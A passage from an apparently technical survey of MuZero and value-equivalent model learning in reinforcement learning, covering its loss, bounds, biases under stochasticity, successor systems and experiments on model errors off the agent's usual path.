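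After the search, MuZero picks an action with probability proportional to $N(z^0,a)^{1/\tau}$. In Atari, the temperature $\tau$ fell from 1 to 0.25 during training. If the aisle has 40 visits and the ramp has 10, the robot takes the ramp 20% of the time at $\tau=1$ and about 0.4% of the time at $\tau=0.25$. The agent's data therefore contain fewer unusual actions as training goes on. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites a result that the visit counts approximate the best trade-off between earning a high value and staying close to the prior.

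The prior also helps MuZero search without the game's rules. MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root, where it can consult the real game. Deeper in the tree, the search can select illegal moves, and the model's output for them is arbitrary because they never occur in the training data. This does little harm because the network quickly learns to give them a very low prior. In the same way, the prior steers the search away from legal actions that the agent has stopped taking, some of which may be good.

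### One training step

MuZero stores its games together with the search results for each move. A training step picks a moment $t$ from a stored game, encodes the observations up to that point, and applies $g$ five times using the five actions that the agent actually took next. It then compares the predictions with what the record contains for the same moments. With $K=5$, the loss is

$$\ell_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^r(r_{t+k},\hat r^k)+\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^v(V_{t+k},\hat v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},P^k)\Big]+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

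where $\ell^r$, $\ell^v$ and $\ell^p$ measure the errors in reward, value and policy, and the last term discourages large network parameters $\theta$.

The reward target $r_{t+k}$ is the reward that the agent received. The policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ is the share of visits that each action got in the search at that moment. Search usually improves on the raw prior, so the prior learns from the search, and the next search starts from a better prior. In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari it combines the next $n=10$ rewards with the search's own value estimate $\nu$ at the end of them:

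$$V_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n}+\gamma^n\nu_{t+n}$$

Training adjusts $h$ and $g$ only to improve the predictions of reward, value and policy. It doesn't decode $z^1$ into an image or compare it with the encoding of the next real observation. If two situations always require the same predictions, the model can give them the same latent state. The latent state that $g$ predicts can also differ from the one that $h$ would compute from the next real observation, as long as $f$ makes the right predictions from both.

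If the recorded action at the dock is the aisle, the loss compares the predicted reward with −1 and the predicted values with what happened later. It also compares the ramp's prior with the share of visits the search gave the ramp, but it does not use the output of $g$ for the ramp.

### Predecessors and first results

MuZero took its search from AlphaZero and its modelling approach from several earlier networks. The Predictron (2017) trained an abstract model whose accumulated rewards had to match the real value, but the model did not include actions. TreeQN (2018) added actions and trained a model so that a tree search over it would approximate the best achievable value. Schrittwieser and colleagues regard Value Prediction Networks (2017) as perhaps the closest precursor. These unrolled a model along real actions and used a simple lookahead search, but they had no policy prior.

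In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, without being given the rules. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. R2D2, the previous best agent, had no model and scored 1,921%. MuZero used 20 billion frames of play to reach its median score, and it still scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward comes only after a long series of correct moves.

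Search helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero benefited from 10 seconds of search per move, although it had trained with about 0.1 seconds, and it performed about as well as AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect simulator. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the policy prior alone already played well. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model was less accurate. An agent with a nearly optimal prior also has little to gain from search, so the levelling off alone doesn't show that the model was less accurate.

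### Reanalysing old data with newer networks

A stored game includes search results from the older, weaker network that played it. Reanalysis reruns the search on the stored observations with the latest network and uses the new visit counts and values as targets. The observations, actions and rewards stay the same. In the 2019 paper, a version that refreshed the policy target in 80% of updates reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent with the same number of frames.

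Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, took this to the extreme case of learning entirely from stored games, with a version called MuZero Unplugged. They trained it on recordings of an older agent, DQN, playing 46 Atari games, and it did at least as well as DQN in 44 of them. Its median normalised score was 265%, compared with 54% for a network that imitated the recorded actions. With only 1% of the data, it scored far higher than the other methods on Asterix but lost at Pong by about 16 points on average, while a more conservative offline method won by about 19.

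Their experiments also show that the model helps even without search. They trained networks to imitate the recorded actions and predict values, then had the agent take the action with the highest predicted value. The median score was 92% with no model, 105% with a model unrolled for one step during training and 159% with one unrolled for five. Part of the model's benefit therefore comes from how it shapes the value estimates.

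In the same paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues considered how training on data from an older policy affects each target. Value targets can be less accurate because they include rewards that the older policy earned. Reward predictions are affected only if some action is missing from the data, because the model then cannot learn that action's reward. They argue that the policy target is unaffected because the search recomputes it for each stored state. But the search relies on the model's rewards and values, so a recomputed target can still be wrong about the ramp if the data never include it.

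Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, point out the related problem that the agent never carries out the refreshed plans, so it collects no new data that would expose their errors. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) says MuZero Unplugged may do badly when coverage is limited or chance events occur. The paper replaces the tree search with one step of lookahead, which scored 43% higher on the Atari benchmark and reached a normalised score of 150% in 1 hour instead of 17.8 hours.

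### Systems that keep the design

UniZero puts MuZero's three functions into one transformer and still takes its policy targets from tree search. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) extends UniZero to ScaleZero, a single model trained on 26 Atari games, 18 simulated control tasks and four text adventures. It performed about as well as agents trained on one task each. Both systems add a self-prediction loss, like the one Voelcker and colleagues combined with IterVAML, so the latent state now has a training target. EfficientZero, another descendant of MuZero, has a similar term called a consistency loss.

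MuZero's tree search needs separate branches, which makes it difficult to apply to continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers such as joint torques. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes continuous control as still challenging for this approach, but MuZero Unplugged handled control tasks with up to 21 numbers per action in 2021, and *EfficientZero V2* (2024) covers both discrete and continuous actions.

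The TD-MPC family does without the tree. It has an encoder, a latent dynamics model, a reward model, a policy prior and value networks, and as *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) explains, it trains them for control and does not reconstruct observations. The planner samples many sequences of $H$ actions and scores each one by

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\hat r(z^k,a^k)+\gamma^H\,\hat v(z^H)$$

The planner samples more action sequences near the best ones, and the agent takes the first action of the resulting plan. The best-known version, TD-MPC2, handles 104 control tasks with the same settings, according to *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026). It predicts about 9,200 latent states for every action it takes. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) builds on TD-MPC2 to reduce this computation.

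Evers and colleagues count the TD-MPC family as value equivalent because, as in MuZero, the reward and value networks train on latent states that the dynamics model has predicted. If the dynamics model makes a large error, these networks learn to compensate for it, but only for the action sequences in the data. Like UniZero, the TD-MPC family keeps MuZero's rewards, values and planning, but also trains the dynamics model to predict the next latent state, whereas MuZero gives the latent state no target of its own.

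### The bound for a single policy

In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues related a simplified MuZero loss to proper value equivalence, which requires a model to give policies their true values. The simplified loss drops the policy term and uses squared errors:

$$\ell(s_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\big(V_{t+k}-\hat v(z^k)\big)^2+\big(r_{t+k}-\hat r(z^k)\big)^2\Big]$$

In this formula, $r_{t+k}$ is the reward for the step that begins at time $t+k$. Let $\pi$ be the behaviour policy and $d_\pi$ the long-run distribution of states that it visits. Write $\|x\|_{d_\pi}$ for the root-mean-square size of $x$ over those states. The result is

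$$\big\|v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^{K}v_\pi\big\|_{d_\pi}^2\;\le\;\kappa\;\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\ell(s)\big]$$

for some constant $\kappa$. The left side measures how much $K$ Bellman updates in the model change the policy's true value function. If they don't change it in any state, the model is properly value equivalent for $\pi$. The proof has four steps:

1. The loss averages squared errors over individual samples. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the loss is at least the squared gap between the expected targets and the expected predictions.
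2. Every term is positive or zero, so dropping some of them can only lower the total. Keep the reward terms and the value terms for $k=0$ and $k=K$. The first of these value terms limits how far $\hat v$ is from its own $n$-step update in the environment. The other limits the value error after $K$ steps in the model.
3. An $n$-step update shrinks any error in the value function by a factor of at least $\gamma^n$. A value estimate that hardly changes under this update must therefore be close to the true one. Precisely, $\|\hat v-v_\pi\|_{d_\pi}\le\|\mathcal T_\pi^n\hat v-\hat v\|_{d_\pi}/(1-\gamma^n)$.
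4. Replace $v_\pi$ with $\hat v$ in the model's $K$-step update. The extra error is at most a multiple of the distance from step 3, and the terms kept in step 2 limit everything else. Squaring and collecting the terms gives $\kappa$.

With the Atari settings of $\gamma=0.997$, $K=5$ and $n=10$, the constant is at least 4,700. An average loss of 0.01 would then allow a root-mean-square error of almost 7 in the value. The bound shows what the loss is meant to achieve, but it is too loose to guarantee that a trained model's values are accurate.

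The proof also needs several assumptions. All the data must come from the current policy, although MuZero replays games from older ones. The value estimate from the search must equal the value network's own estimate. Unrolling the model along recorded actions must give, on average, what the model predicts for the policy. Finally, the largest error of $\hat v$ in any state must be at most a fixed multiple of its typical error in the states that the policy visits, because the model may predict states that the policy seldom reaches. Grimm and colleagues call this last assumption modest, but Voelcker and colleagues traced failures of value-aware training to value networks whose output was arbitrary in unvisited states.

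Even with all these assumptions, the bound covers only one policy and ignores states that this policy never visits. It is therefore much weaker than a guarantee of optimal planning, which requires correct values for every deterministic policy.

The actual loss is somewhat stricter than the bound suggests, because it compares predictions for each action separately. If the robot takes the ramp once in 100 visits to the dock and the model predicts a reward of 3 instead of 7, the squared error of 16 adds an average of 0.16 per visit, even though the policy's value at the dock would be off by only 0.04. The loss therefore weights errors on each action sequence by how often the agent takes it, so errors on sequences the agent never takes add nothing.

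Grimm and colleagues tried to make the model accurate for more policies. They stored past versions of the policy with their value functions, and added a loss that required the model to also predict those values. On the 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames and no replay of old games, this gave a small but significant improvement in the median score. Replaying old games may already provide some of the same benefit. Both methods extend the model's accuracy only to what the agent has done before.

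### What theory proves for linear systems

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, asked whether a MuZero-style method can provably find a good latent model. They studied a classical control problem in which the hidden state $x$, the control $u$ and the observation $y$ follow

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+\text{noise},\qquad y_t=Cx_t+\text{noise}$$

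with Gaussian noise and a cost that is quadratic in $x$ and $u$. If the matrices are known, control theory gives the best controller exactly. Here the learner doesn't know the matrices that govern the system, and it never tries to predict observations.

The method applies random Gaussian controls and records one long run. It fits a quadratic function that predicts the total cost of the next few steps from recent observations and controls, and extracts a latent state from that function. A second fit predicts the costs from one step later, which gives the latent dynamics. The method then computes the best controller for this learned model. With high probability, the controller's average cost provably exceeds the best possible by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the length of the run.

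The analysis also revealed a problem with learning dynamics from costs alone. If the cost is the squared length of the latent state, then (3, 4) and (−4, 3) both have a cost of 25, because rotating a state doesn't change its length. Two separate fits may therefore learn different rotations, and the predicted next state then doesn't match the encoding of the next observation. Tian and colleagues fix this with an extra regression that aligns the two. The regression gives the latent state a target, whereas MuZero's loss has no such target. They say MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead, but they don't analyse that version because the mathematics becomes much harder.

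Learning from costs also needs more data. The error falls with $T$ at the same rate as in standard methods that predict observations, but it grows faster with the size of the system because each step gives only one number to learn from instead of a whole observation.

The theorem requires a system that is stable without control. The controls must be able to influence every part of the state, and every part must eventually affect both the observations and the costs. The cost requirement excludes hidden states with parts that never affect the task, where ignoring irrelevant detail should help most. The random controls matter just as much, because they push the system in every direction regardless of cost. The theorem does not cover learners like MuZero, which gathers its data by following its own search.

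## Biased losses in environments with chance

When outcomes involve chance, a model with the lowest possible value-aware loss can still give wrong values, even with unlimited data from situations that the agent visits constantly. Jiang showed this in 2024 with a two-step example, using a simplified MuZero loss that scores only reward predictions.

### A false model with a lower loss

The agent starts in a state where either action, left or right, leads to A or C with equal probability. It then chooses left or right again and collects a reward. A third state, B, is possible in principle but never occurs.

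| State | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The data come from a policy that picks every action by coin toss. As in MuZero's training, the model starts from the first state and follows the recorded actions. It samples the middle state itself. The true model samples A or C with equal probability, while a false model always predicts B. Both models have the correct rewards for each state.

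Suppose the second recorded action was left (the case of right is symmetrical).

1. The agent was really in A or C with equal probability, so the real reward was 1 or 0.
2. The true model also samples A or C, but independently of where the agent really went. Its predicted reward is wrong half the time, with a squared error of 1, so its expected loss is 1/2.
3. The false model always predicts a reward of 1/2. It is always wrong by 1/2, so its expected loss is 1/4.

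Training therefore favours the false model. The best policy, which goes left in A and right in C, earns 1 every time, but the false model assigns every policy a value of 1/2. A planner using that model would have no reason to check which state came up before acting.

The lack of data on B does not cause the bias. If B really occurred 10% of the time, and A and C 45% each, the false model would still have the lower loss, at 0.225 compared with 0.45 for the true model. The data also cover the best policy well, since that policy visits its state-action pairs only twice as often as the coin-tossing policy does.

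The true model's loss of 1/2 is the sum of two variances, 1/4 from the real reward and 1/4 from the model's own sampling. The false model has no sampling variance, so its loss is only 1/4. Averaging the true model's predictions over many samples would remove its sampling variance, but the two models would then tie at 1/4. Jiang points out that the loss replays actions without regard to the states in which the agent chose them. Any fixed pair of actions earns 1/2 on average in both models, so only a policy that reacts to the middle state can distinguish them.

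### One family of losses

In their 2025 paper, Voelcker and colleagues treat IterVAML and MuZero as members of one family, with two settings $m$ and $b$:

$$\ell_{m,b}=\mathbb E\Big[\big(\hat v(\hat s_m)-[\mathcal T_\pi^{\,b}v_{\text{tar}}](s_m)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\hat s_m$ is a state the model samples after $m$ steps, and $s_m$ is the state the agent actually reached. The target applies $b$ Bellman updates to $v_{\text{tar}}$, usually an older copy of the value estimate $\hat v$. In practice, implementations replace these updates with $b$ recorded rewards and the value of the state that follows them.

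With $m\ge1$ and $b=0$, this loss is IterVAML with a single model sample. With $m\ge1$ and $b\ge1$, it is MuZero's value loss. With $m=0$, it doesn't use the model and reduces to temporal-difference (TD) learning, the standard way to train a value function from real transitions.

Voelcker and colleagues ask which of these losses are calibrated. Suppose the aim is a model with the correct expected next value, and the candidates include every model that achieves this. A loss is calibrated if all the models that minimise it are among them. The single-sample version of IterVAML fails this test. Writing $\hat v$ for the value function on both sides, its expected value is

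$$\ell_{1,0}=\big(\mathbb E_{\tilde p}[\hat v]-\mathbb E_{p}[\hat v]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_{\tilde p}(\hat v)+\mathrm{Var}_{p}(\hat v)$$

The squared difference is the value-aware loss that the designer wants to minimise. The environment's variance, $\mathrm{Var}_p$, is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which model has the lowest loss. The model's variance, $\mathrm{Var}_{\tilde p}$, causes the bias, because making the model less random than the environment can lower the loss.

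If states A, B and C are worth 0, 2 and 10, the A-B-C action has a true expected value of 5, but a model that always predicts B gives 2.

| Loss | True probabilities | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| One model sample | 50 | 34 |
| Average of two model samples | 37.5 | 34 |
| Average of two samples, corrected | 25 | 34 |

With one sample, the model with the lowest loss always predicts the state whose value is closest to the expected value, even if the two values are far apart. Averaging $k$ samples divides the model's variance by $k$, which weakens the bias but doesn't remove it. With four samples, the model with the lowest loss predicts B two-thirds of the time and C one-third, which gives an expected value of 4.67.

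The correction estimates the remaining variance from the same samples and subtracts it:

$$\big(\hat\mu-\hat v(s_m)\big)^2-\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\hat v(\hat s_m^{\,i})-\hat\mu\big)^2$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average value of the $k$ sampled states. This needs at least two samples. Voelcker and colleagues prove that subtracting the variance makes the loss calibrated. The main text of their paper prints $1/k$ in place of $1/(k(k-1))$, which is the same only for two samples. Their control experiments used four, and with four the printed formula would subtract too much and reward the model for being random.

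A similar bias affects an older method that trains a value function to agree with its own Bellman update. Removing that bias requires two independent next states from the same real situation, but the environment usually supplies only one, while a model can supply as many as the designer wants. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) addresses a related bias towards low-variance test functions by subtracting a loss fitted on a second set of transitions.

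### Why the correction does not fix MuZero's values

MuZero's loss trains the value function along with the model, which introduces another bias. Voelcker et al. (2023) proved that minimizing this loss can yield the wrong value function even when the model is a perfect stochastic copy of the environment.

When a perfect model of the A-B-C action samples A, the recorded episode went to A half the time and to C half the time. The loss therefore pulls the value of A towards 0 in half the cases and towards 10 in the other half, and it does the same to the value of C. If nothing else trains these two values, both end up at 5. The average is right, but the agent can no longer tell the good outcome from the bad one.

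With the variance subtracted, the loss constrains only the average of the values of A and C. It is at its minimum whenever that average is 5, which holds for the true values, 0 and 10, but also for 5 and 5, or 10 and 0. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with a separate TD loss.

| Loss | What it trains | With a deterministic model | With a stochastic model |
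|---|---|---|---|
| IterVAML | Model | Calibrated | Biased, but correctable |
| MuZero | Model and values | Calibrated | Biased; no simple correction for the values |
| TD learning | Values | Calibrated | Calibrated |

The 2025 paper reaches the same conclusions for deterministic and random environments, because the harmful variance comes from the model. This is slightly too strict for IterVAML. In a deterministic environment, a stochastic model avoids the bias if it can reduce its randomness to zero, although a model of limited capacity may be unable to reduce it that far.

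### Deterministic models in random environments

MuZero's own model is deterministic, so the table lists its loss as calibrated. This calibration can be useful because a deterministic model can, under certain conditions, give correct values in a random environment. The 2023 paper proves this, which settles a conjecture from the paper on Value Prediction Networks.

The proof relies on the expected next value lying between the lowest and highest state values. If the states form a connected space and the value function is continuous, some state has that expected value, and the model can predict that state. The theorem also requires continuous transition probabilities and an encoder that maps different states to different latent states. With three states A, B and C, worth 0, 2 and 10, no state is worth 5, so the argument fails.

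This supports the common practice of using deterministic models with value-aware losses, whereas a likelihood-trained model has to represent the whole distribution of next states. But the theorem shows only that a suitable model exists, not that training will find it, and it covers one value function and one step. In Jiang's example, a model that always predicts A gives the correct value of 1 for the best policy, but it also gives 1 for the policy of always going left, whose true value is 1/2. A model that always predicts B gives the correct value for always going left but the wrong value for the best policy.

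The self-prediction loss that these systems use for stability causes a further problem because it pulls the prediction towards the average encoding of the next states. The value computed from that average encoding generally differs from the expected value of the next states. If two equally likely next states have encodings −1 and 1, and the value is the square of the encoding, the expected value is 1, but the average encoding is 0, which has a value of 0. The two values are equal if the value function is linear in the encoding. Jiang describes another bias in losses of this kind, which arises when the encoder is trained too, because it can lower the loss by discarding whatever is hard to predict.

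### What the experiments found

The clearest evidence comes from the 2023 paper's 50-state random problems. The table gives the average value error for models flexible enough to represent the whole environment.

| Probability of the most likely next state | IterVAML | MuZero | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 2.55 | 0.002 |
| 0.75 | 0.003 | 2.51 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

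At 0.75, MuZero's error is about 900 times IterVAML's, although neither capacity nor coverage was a limitation. When Voelcker and colleagues replaced MuZero's value updates with TD learning inside the model, the difference almost disappeared, so the value updates were responsible. MuZero also did badly in some deterministic problems when its models were small, because they could not become fully deterministic.

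In the 2023 paper, Voelcker and colleagues also tested a simulated humanoid that has to run, with random noise added to its actions and eight runs per method. Noise of up to 0.2 in either direction did little harm. At 0.4, performance with MuZero's loss fell to the level of self-prediction alone, while IterVAML stayed above it. They attribute this to the bias they proved. However, the drop may have another cause, because the models in this test were deterministic and their later table lists MuZero's loss as calibrated for such models.

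The 2025 paper reports tests on 1,000 problems of the same kind. The correction made no difference when the environment was nearly deterministic. With more randomness, corrected IterVAML reliably gave the lowest value error. The corrected MuZero loss still had trouble when there was little randomness, because training evened out the values of different states faster than it reduced the model's variance.

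Results on robot control were less consistent. Voelcker and colleagues compared stochastic and deterministic latent models on three humanoid tasks and four tasks with a simulated dog:

- On the humanoid tasks, the correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss and helped IterVAML only slightly. The best results overall came from IterVAML with a deterministic model, which needs no correction.
- On the dog tasks, the correction mattered less, but stochastic models did better than deterministic ones.

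The simulator is deterministic in all seven tasks, so the advantage on the dog tasks cannot come from modeling randomness in the environment. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that randomness in the model makes its errors harder to exploit. The correction made IterVAML's models more random, as intended, but did not noticeably reduce their value error. These experiments support using stochastic models on some tasks, but they provide little evidence about how the correction performs in control tasks where chance matters.

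Models trained to predict observations can also understate randomness. *STORI* (2025) added random events to Atari games and tested two such systems, DreamerV3 and STORM. In BankHeist, the true variance rose by about 300, but the models' predicted variance hardly changed.

### Stochastic MuZero

DeepMind's Stochastic MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser describes in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022), changes MuZero's architecture to handle chance by splitting each transition in two. The action leads deterministically to an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the next roll of the dice. A chance outcome then leads from the afterstate to the next state. The search tree alternates between states, where it chooses actions by MuZero's usual score, and afterstates, where it samples chance outcomes from the model's predicted probabilities.

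During training, an encoder assigns the next real observation one of a fixed number of codes, 32 in *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022). The model receives this code when it predicts the next state, and a separate part learns how likely each code is. Voelcker and colleagues object that the new design leaves MuZero's value loss unchanged, but the code ties the model's prediction to what really happened. In Jiang's example, if the codes distinguish A from C, the true model predicts A whenever the agent reached A, and its loss is zero. This removes the independent sampling that caused the bias, provided the codes capture every outcome that matters.

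Stochastic MuZero matched MuZero at Go, where its model learned to use a single chance outcome. It was much stronger than MuZero at 2048, a puzzle game with random tiles, and beat earlier agents that had the exact simulator. In backgammon, it used a much smaller search than the program GNUbg Grandmaster and still outperformed it. Its backgammon model learned 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice.

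## What the models get wrong off the path

Even when every action has one fixed outcome, so that chance does not bias MuZero's loss, the loss gives most weight to the action sequences that the agent takes most often. He et al. measured how this affects trained models on three deterministic tasks: Cart Pole, a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole for 100,000 steps, 30 on Lunar Lander for 1 million and 20 on Breakout for 500,000, and saved copies of each agent's networks during training.

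To test a model, they took a real state and a sequence of $h$ actions and compared the rewards that the model predicted with the rewards that the environment gave:

$$\text{error}=\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\hat r_{t+k}\Big|$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the real reward after $k$ steps and $\hat r_{t+k}$ is the predicted one. This measure doesn't use the value network. For a whole policy, it averages the differences over the sequences the policy might take and then takes the absolute value, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

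The easiest case for a model is the policy that collected its data. Under that policy, the errors were close to zero for short sequences but grew steadily with length, up to the lengths used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The models were therefore not value equivalent even for the one policy that Grimm and colleagues' bound covers.

### Unlikely actions and later policies

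He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. Cart Pole has two actions, so each state had 256 sequences. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. In all three tasks, the model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences. The pattern seemed to get stronger with more training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became more predictable and its data contained fewer alternatives.

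Lack of data may not be the whole explanation. A trained agent avoids action sequences that drop the pole or crash the lander. Rewards change abruptly when that happens, so these sequences could be harder to predict even if the data covered all sequences equally.

Most of the 256 sequences are also ones that no sensible policy would take. A more useful test is whether a model can show that another policy is better than the current one. He et al. used the model from one stage of an agent's training to evaluate its policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the later, better policies. Searching deeper in a model will not find a better policy if the model does not show that the policy is better.

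The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards. Over 50 steps, the mismatch between models and policies was generally clearer, but errors were also much larger because they compounded far beyond the length used in training. Every comparison started from states the agent visited at the model's own stage of training, so the test may understate errors in states that only the later policy reaches.

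### Search without the policy prior

MuZero's search normally visits actions more often when the policy prior favours them. To find out how much the search depends on this guidance, He and colleagues replaced the prior with a uniform one. They also removed the value network from the search and estimated the value at the end of each simulated path by playing random actions in the model. As a control, they ran the same searches with the true rules of each task.

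| Task | Learned model, no prior | Learned model, with prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree, but far less well than with the true rules | Better than the prior alone, but the gain is limited |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the prior alone, but the gain is limited |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations, but does not beat the prior alone |

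In Cart Pole, when agents had trained for 2,000 steps, search with the prior stayed closer to the agent's usual actions than search without it, and the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller. Besides saving time, the prior therefore keeps the search where the model is more accurate.

This protects the delivery robot if the model overrates the ramp, but it also prevents the search from detecting when the ramp is better. The restriction that makes MuZero's search reliable therefore also limits how much the search can improve the policy.

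*Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves a related result for planners that start from a random sample of short action sequences. The model's error on these first candidates is at most its error on the training data plus a penalty that grows with the difference between the candidates and the training data. The result covers only one prediction step, and it stops applying directly once the planner begins to refine its candidates towards whatever the model rates highly.

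Jinke He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the agent a better way to represent values and policies. Experiments with MuZero Unplugged support this, since training with a model helped even when the agent didn't search.

The failures are limited evidence against the model, partly because this test was harder on it than MuZero's normal search. Random play at the end of each path takes the model far from familiar behaviour. With the value network in place, the same agents did substantially better with search than with the prior alone throughout training. In Breakout, removing the prior hurt search with the learned model no more than search with the true rules, so the failure there is weaker evidence against the model.

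Jinke He and colleagues say their conclusions do not carry over directly to other model-based methods, especially those with additional training losses. Their Breakout agents used EfficientZero's code without its improvements, such as the consistency loss. They suspect that losses with richer targets would generalise better when data are scarce, but they did not test this.

### What search contributes to MuZero

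If search improves a trained policy so little, why does MuZero need it? In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) compared versions of MuZero that used search for different purposes. Their eight tasks included Atari games, robot control, Go on a small board and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They scaled the scores so that a randomly initialised policy got 0% and full MuZero got 100%.

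| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it produced better targets and more useful data. Searching at test time added little on most tasks, although it was important in Go and in Acrobot, which involves swinging up a two-part arm.

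One possible reason is that a well-trained prior leaves little to improve. Hamrick and colleagues found some support for this. When they gave trained agents the true simulator, up to 625 simulations per move raised the median score by only about two percentage points. But this cannot fully explain He and colleagues' results in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, where search improved on the prior much more with the true rules than with the learned model.

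Hamrick and colleagues also tried breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the true simulator and the value network was the only learned part left. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five actions once and pick the one with the highest estimated value, but this worked far worse than following the prior. The likely cause is that the value network is also inaccurate after actions the agent rarely takes. Even a perfect model would therefore not make unrestricted search reliable.

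The problem is not specific to value-equivalent training either. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct observations, it became slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

Search helped a little in unfamiliar surroundings. Agents trained on between 5 and 100 mazes of Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman, were tested on new mazes. With the learned model, performance rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the true simulator, it rose further and began to fall only at 3,125. Even with the true simulator, performance stayed well below what an agent could achieve by training on the new mazes.

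### What the latent states show

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, studied what happens to MuZero's latent states when the loss sets no target for them. They trained small agents on MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The latent state had only four numbers, so they could plot most of its structure in three dimensions.

The encoder had recovered much of the car's position and speed, although the agent learned only from rewards and targets that depend on them. It also separated some neighbouring states that the car could not quickly move between. De Vries and colleagues then plotted one successful run twice, first by encoding every real observation, and then by encoding only the starting observation and letting the model predict the rest from the recorded actions. The two paths went through completely different parts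 of the latent space, and the same happened in repeated experiments.

This divergence does not necessarily make the predictions wrong. De Vries and colleagues tested this by "blindfolding" agents, giving them a real observation only once every set number of steps. All the agents still solved MountainCar with ten steps between observations, and one that had trained with an added self-prediction loss solved it with 200. Each setting was run only once. A blindfolded agent also mostly follows plans it has practised, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar actions.

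The added loss also made agents learn faster on MountainCar, where reward is rare. It did not help on Cart Pole, where MuZero solved the task about 75% of the time and AlphaZero, with a perfect model, solved it consistently.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder that turns latent states back into images. They studied Go on a small board, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder had little overall effect on playing strength. In the board games, the predicted positions stayed recognisable for many steps. In the Atari games, the predictions became much less accurate beyond the five steps used in training, and small moving objects such as the ball could blur.

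Guei and colleagues tested the finished networks on unfamiliar states by giving them positions from the agent's earliest games. Errors were generally larger than on positions from recent games. In Gomoku, the search also reached impossible positions, such as a second stone on an occupied point, and the boards decoded from these positions became blurry. The value estimates were more robust, remaining accurate for about ten imagined moves after the game had ended.

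Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero can still play well because its search averages many value estimates. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so an average over 15 or 30 steps was much more accurate than a single estimate. In Pong, the errors tended to go in one direction, and averaging made no real difference. Planning therefore corrects only errors that cancel out, and a plan whose value the model consistently overestimates will still look good after averaging.

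Go and Gomoku agents kept improving with more search simulations, but agents playing Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse after thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated value errors were responsible, though they did not isolate the cause.

### A false model that fits almost any dataset

The experiments show that errors are larger for unfamiliar behaviour, but not whether a better training loss could have avoided this with the same data. Jiang's second counterexample shows that a better loss sometimes could.

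In a corridor like the one described earlier, an agent chooses left or right 20 times, and both choices always lead to the same next cell. On the last choice, left earns 1 and right earns 0. The data again come from an agent that tosses a coin for every choice.

A false model could use a record of every choice so far as its state. It could predict the same rewards as the true model, except that it predicts a reward of 100 for choosing right 20 times in a row, which actually earns 0.

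1. A MuZero-style loss follows the recorded actions through the model and compares the predicted rewards with the real ones. The false model passes this test for every sequence except the one with 20 rights.
2. Coin tosses produce that sequence about once in a million trajectories, so a dataset of 100,000 trajectories has only a 9% chance of containing it.
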